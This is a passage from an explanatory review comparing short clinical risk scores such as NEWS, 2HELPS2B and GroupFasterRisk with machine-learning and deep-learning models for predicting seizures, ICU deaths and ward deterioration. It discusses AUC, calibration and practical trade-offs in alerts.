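This was not an external test, because the database had grown by 2,289 recordings since the 2017 study that produced 2HELPS2B, and most of the recordings were therefore ones its developers had used. The network was also given only what trained readers had found in the EEG. A network given the raw recording might detect things they had missed.

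### What 0.02 of AUC means for 1,000 patients

A simple example gives a rough idea of how many decisions would change, which an AUC does not measure. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients will have a seizure, and each model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for these patients and one for the other 850. The distance between the curves then determines the AUC, and the hospital can choose any cut-off.

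| Hospital's rule | AUC 0.83 | AUC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor enough patients to catch 135 of the 150 seizures | 402 monitored unnecessarily | 363 monitored unnecessarily |
| Monitor only the 300 patients with the highest risk | 109 seizures caught | 113 seizures caught |

The better model would spare 39 patients an unnecessary recording, or catch about five more seizures with the same number of machines. These gains would be worth having if the model required no extra resources, but they could disappear if it needed 40 inputs and staff left some blank.

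Results at a particular cut-off can be quite different from what the AUCs suggest. With a cut-off of 5%, 2HELPS2B would release about 430 of 1,000 patients from monitoring, and about 13 of them would have seizures. The network would release 380, of whom about 11 would have seizures. The score has the lower AUC, but it would free 50 more machines and miss seizures in only one or two more patients. The net benefit is practically the same, at 0.120 for the score and 0.119 for the network.

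This does not show that the score is better at finding low-risk patients. If a hospital raised the network's cut-off slightly to also release 430 patients, the network might miss fewer seizures than the score. The counts of missed seizures are also approximate, because the 97% has a confidence interval of 96% to 98%.

### Deaths in intensive care

A larger test used intensive care data, which include more measurements. Zhu and colleagues trained GroupFasterRisk on MIMIC III, a database from one Boston hospital covering 2001 to 2012. They then tested the resulting scores on more than 100,000 patients from eICU, a database of American intensive care units from 2014 and 2015 that does not include that hospital.

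The existing scores were OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE IV, which all estimate the risk of dying in hospital. The size column gives the number of separate coefficients, including one for each step of a variable.

| Score | Variables | Size | AUC in Boston | AUC in eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 34 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 47 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 50 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
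| SAPS II | 17 | 58 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 80 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | at least 142 | not available | 0.871 |

With ten variables each, GroupFasterRisk had an AUC 0.039 higher than OASIS in the outside hospitals. The OASIS developers had also relied on algorithms, using a genetic algorithm to pick the variables and another heuristic search to set the points, so part of the gain probably comes from a better search. APACHE IV had a slightly higher AUC than the 40-variable score, but it needs more than three times as many variables. The team could not calculate it for the Boston patients because the reason for admission was too hard to extract from the records.

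The calibration results favour the new scores too strongly. In eICU, the number of deaths was about 52% of what SAPS II predicted and 72% of what APACHE IV predicted, while the 15-variable GroupFasterRisk score was within 5% for both men and women. However, Zhu and colleagues had first recalibrated their own scores on 2,000 eICU patients using isotonic regression, which replaces the predicted risks with locally observed ones while ensuring that risk never falls as the score rises. They describe no such step for the older scores, which date from 1993 (SAPS II) and 2006 (APACHE IV). A hospital could correct much of the older scores' error in the same way. Recalibration barely affects the AUC, so the comparison of how well the scores rank patients by risk is more reliable.

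Zhu and colleagues also trained several machine-learning models on all 49 candidate variables. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had the highest AUC of all. It had about a million parameters, compared with about a thousand for XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, and at most 82 for GroupFasterRisk. They describe their scores' performance as comparable to that of these models.

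None of the listed comparison methods was a deep network, so the paper's claim that its scores match black boxes is based on comparisons with trees and regressions. The data also limited what any method could gain, because for repeated measurements such as heart rate, the models received only the highest and lowest values from the first 24 hours. A deep network given the hourly record could in principle also use the order of events.

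Training a short score also takes plenty of data. A ten-variable score trained only on the 3,505 Boston patients with sepsis had an AUC of 0.684 for sepsis patients in eICU, compared with 0.776 for the ten-variable score trained on all the Boston patients.

Results from very small datasets are much less informative. Pajor, Żołnierek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of feature discretization on classification performance*, report that RiskSLIM did at least as well as gradient boosting and random forests on two medical problems. One dataset had 299 patients with heart failure and the other had 149 records of treatment for kidney cancer, so the test sets had only about 60 and 30 records. Complex models have little chance to learn reliable interactions from so few patients. For heart failure, the team also took the rival models' results from another paper instead of running those models on the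 same test patients.

### Early warnings on hospital wards

The best evidence against simple scores comes from early-warning systems, which alert staff when a patient on an ordinary ward may be about to deteriorate. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives up to three points for each of seven observations, such as heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness. A breathing rate of 12 to 20 a minute scores zero, 21 to 24 scores two, and 25 or more scores three. Hospitals commonly treat a total of five as moderate risk and seven as high.

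Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six systems on 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The event to predict was death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. It happened in 4.6% of admissions, or 46 per 1,000. The team chose cut-offs for the other systems that matched the sensitivity of NEWS at five points and its specificity at seven. This table converts their counts for four of the systems into figures per 1,000 admissions:

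| System | AUC | Patients with a moderate alert | Events caught | Patients with a high alert | Events caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 203 | 39 | 129 | 35 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 318 | 39 | 142 | 31 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 210 | 33 | 80 | 22 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 335 | 38 | 105 | 25 |

eCART, a boosted-tree model, caught as many events as NEWS at the moderate level while raising alerts for 115 fewer patients in every 1,000. This is a much larger practical difference than in the seizure study. Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore them. At the high level, eCART caught four more events with 13 fewer alerts.

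The other two AI systems did worse than NEWS, a free score that a nurse can calculate on paper, so complexity alone gave no advantage. One of the two, the Epic Deterioration Index, comes from the company whose records software covers almost half of American acute-care beds.

eCART's lead warrants some caution. The study lists AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for eCART, among its affiliations. The Epic and Rothman scores were in use in these hospitals, so doctors may have acted on them and prevented some of the events they predicted, whereas the team calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored data. In two earlier studies at other universities, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS. At the moderate level, NEWS typically gave its first alert 31 hours before the event, compared with 22 hours for eCART.

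The outcome depends partly on what staff already know, because a transfer to intensive care is a doctor's decision, often based on the same vital signs that the model uses. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts may concern patients staff were already worried about.

### Where the lead over NEWS comes from

eCART differs from NEWS in its inputs, its method and the amount of data behind it. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it on 901,491 admissions to hospitals in Illinois. It has 97 inputs, including laboratory results, nursing assessments and trends over time. They tested it on 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals elsewhere, together with an older version, eCARTv2, which uses logistic regression:

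| System | AUC |
|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.834 |
| eCARTv2 | 0.775 |
| NEWS | 0.766 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | 0.704 |

The figures are lower than at Yale partly because the team counted every observation instead of one per admission. The total lead over NEWS is almost the same, at 0.068 compared with 0.066. The older eCART accounts for only 0.009 of it, and the rest came with the new version. Because that version changed several things, these results cannot separate the effect of boosted trees from that of the added inputs.

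Repeated measurement matters. Two of the four most important inputs in eCARTv5 are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, neither of which is in NEWS. If a patient breathes 20 times a minute now but breathed 28 times a minute this morning, NEWS gives no points for breathing, while eCARTv5 can use the earlier peak. Trends can also prevent false alarms, because a heart rate that is always high is less worrying than one that has just risen.

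The advantage may depend on how often staff take these measurements. In the largest of the three hospital systems, where breathing-rate trends were more often missing, the old regression had a reported AUC of 0.812, compared with 0.807 for eCARTv5. These results seem inconsistent with the statement in the paper's text that eCARTv5 was ahead in every hospital.

*Improved inpatient deterioration detection in general wards by using time-series vital signs* separately tests the value of past measurements. Its machine-learned model used only heart rate, systolic blood pressure and breathing rate, but followed them for up to 48 hours. Among 16,865 admissions, the model detected more deteriorations than the other methods at the same specificity.

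Better use of the same inputs can also help. *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* (2023) compares models on emergency admissions to a hospital in Abu Dhabi. Each model used only the seven observations in NEWS, taken at a single moment. NEWS had an AUC of 0.682, a neural network 0.756 and boosted trees 0.778. The trees' lead of 0.096 over NEWS is larger than eCART's lead at Yale.

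That gain is probably larger than most hospitals should expect. The models learned from other patients at the same hospital, whereas NEWS was developed elsewhere and did unusually badly there. But NEWS's cut-offs do have one likely weakness. At least half of the recorded breathing rates were between 18 and 20, where NEWS gives no points, so it cannot use breathing rate to tell these patients apart.

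The studies do not support a single percentage for how much of the gap comes from more inputs and how much from repeated measurement or a better method. Refitting can help a great deal where NEWS suits the patients poorly. In the American hospitals, the older regression brought only a small gain, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the new inputs, the trees or both.

The deep network was also not the best model in Abu Dhabi. Deep networks have done better in other studies of vital signs. A study by Thiele and others, which *MultiCardioNet* summarises, used four vital signs to predict deterioration in intensive care ten hours ahead. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.814, while logistic regression, a random forest and two other methods ranged from 0.762 to 0.781. But the study defined deterioration by qSOFA, a short score that includes breathing rate and blood pressure.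 The network was therefore partly predicting later values of its own inputs, which is easier than predicting death.

### Could an optimised score catch up?

None of these ward studies tested a score from RiskSLIM or FasterRisk; they used NEWS to represent all simple scores. An optimised score could improve on NEWS in at least three ways.

An optimised score could use cut-offs that fit the data better, for example by separating breathing rates of 18 and 20. It could include information that the NEWS family leaves out, such as age, frailty and laboratory results, which *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* lists as gaps in the updated version, NEWS2. It could also use recent history, through yes-or-no features such as "highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours at least 25". The intensive care scores from GroupFasterRisk already use daily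 highs and lows, and a hospital's records system could fill in such items automatically.

New bedside observations might help too. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* reports on a model that combines eight of them. Useful observations included mental state, breathing effort, skin appearance and how quickly colour returns to the skin after pressure. The model predicted death within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.707 for NEWS. The patients were exceptionally ill, and 93% already had at least five NEWS points, enough to trigger an alert. The advantage could be smaller on an ordinary ward.

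In intensive care, GroupFasterRisk gained 0.039 over OASIS and 0.015 over SAPS II, each time using no more variables than the score it was compared with. A similar gain over NEWS would close between a quarter and three-fifths of eCART's lead at Yale. This is only a rough guide because wards differ from intensive care units, but it suggests that an optimised score is unlikely to match eCART without history or laboratory results.

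Even with these inputs, a short score would still add up separate effects, while boosted trees can learn that a fast heart rate means something different in a patient with a fever. How much this matters is uncertain. A direct test would train an optimised score on the same 901,491 admissions as eCARTv5, with the same 97 inputs available, and compare the two models in the same 21 hospitals.

### Scans and EEG signals

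A scan consists of hundreds of thousands of pixel values that mean nothing individually. A points table cannot sensibly assign points to the brightness of one pixel, so a score can use a scan only after a person or a program has measured something in it. Deep networks can learn directly from the pixels. They can also learn from a doctor's free-text notes, which a score can use only after someone has coded them.

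Grzeszczyk and colleagues tested whether using images directly improves prediction. Their data on pulmonary hypertension included frames from heart scans and a table of patient details and measurements taken from those scans. They trained models on the frames, the table or both to estimate the pressure in the lung artery. "Correct diagnoses" is the share of test cases that each model placed on the right side of the diagnostic threshold.

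| Model | Data used | Average error | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-item RegScore | Table | 8.5 mmHg | 86.6% |
| 50-item RegScore | Table | 7.8 mmHg | 88.1% |
| Random forest | Table | 7.6 mmHg | 87.1% |
| ResNet-50, a standard image network | Images | 8.2 mmHg | 84.8% |
| TIP, a network for images and tables | Both | 6.9 mmHg | 88.6% |
| Personalised five-item score | Both | 7.2 mmHg | 89.4% |

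The standard image network did worse than a random forest that used only the table. The table already contained useful measurements extracted from the scans, while the network had to learn them from fewer than 1,800 training examples. TIP, which used both the scans and the table, estimated the pressure best. But its lead over the 50-item score almost disappeared in diagnosis, at 88.6% against 88.1%. A more precise estimate changes a yes-or-no decision only for patients near the threshold.

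EEG recordings also seem to contain information that readers do not see. In *Machine-learning for the prediction of one-year seizure recurrence based on routine electroencephalography*, software calculated features from raw 20-minute recordings to predict whether patients would have another seizure within a year. In 261 later patients, these features had an AUC of 0.63, barely above the 0.61 for the abnormal discharges that readers can see. Using the discharges first, and the features only for recordings without any, raised the AUC to 0.70. This was a different task from predicting seizures during a hospital stay, and the features were computed by formula, so the result is weak evidence of how well a deep network would read a continuous EEG.

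### Models pretrained on records and tables

Long medical histories also do not fit on a score sheet. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko and colleagues (2025) trained a network, Delphi-2M, on the health histories of about 400,000 people in the UK Biobank. It predicts more than 1,000 diseases from the order and timing of a person's earlier ones. The team then tested it, without retraining, on 1.9 million people in Denmark.

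The network's reported accuracy is comparable to that of existing models for single diseases. Its main advantage is therefore that it also covers conditions for which nobody has built a score. Comparable accuracy is not a reason to switch for a clinic that cares about one disease and already has a good score for it.

Pretraining has also improved networks' predictions on ordinary tables, where boosted trees long did better. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a network called TabPFN on a vast number of artificial tables. It makes predictions for a new table within seconds, without the usual training. On datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed boosted trees tuned for hours.

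This weakens any general claim that deep networks cannot outperform other methods on tabular data. It does not show how much better they would predict than an optimised risk score on clinical findings, because the main comparisons were with other general-purpose methods. The seizure data suggest that there can be little room for improvement when experts have already chosen and coded the inputs.

### Letting a network feed a short score

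A hospital may be able to use a deep network and a short score together. The network reads the scan or signal, and the score combines the network's findings with other facts about the patient. In the simplest version, the findings have names and fixed points, so the hospital can measure the network's errors separately for each one. For example, a network could look for BIRDs and enter them into 2HELPS2B.

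The personalised score from Grzeszczyk and colleagues goes further. It works as follows:

1. TIP reads three frames from the patient's heart scan together with the table of measurements, and condenses them into a list of numbers.
2. A further layer uses TIP's output to rate every yes-or-no feature in the table for this patient.
3. The model keeps the five features with the highest ratings and ignores the rest.
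4. It adds up the weights of these five features to estimate the pressure.

The design lost little accuracy. Its average error was 0.3 mmHg larger than TIP's alone, and it had the highest share of correct diagnoses of the models tested, although it led TIP by less than one percentage point. Without the images, its error rose from 7.2 to 7.6 mmHg, so the scans added information that the table lacked.

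The doctor can read a five-line sum for each patient, but the network chooses the lines, and nobody can follow how. Another patient may get a different five, so staff cannot learn the score, print it on a card or check it for implausible items before using it. A fixed score that uses findings supplied by the network would avoid these problems, though it would lose any information in the scan that doesn't correspond to a named finding.

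All 2,051 pressure measurements came from one registry of patients at a specialist centre, most of whom had the condition, and the test set had only 261 of them. A hospital with different scanners or fewer severe cases would therefore need to test the network and the score together.
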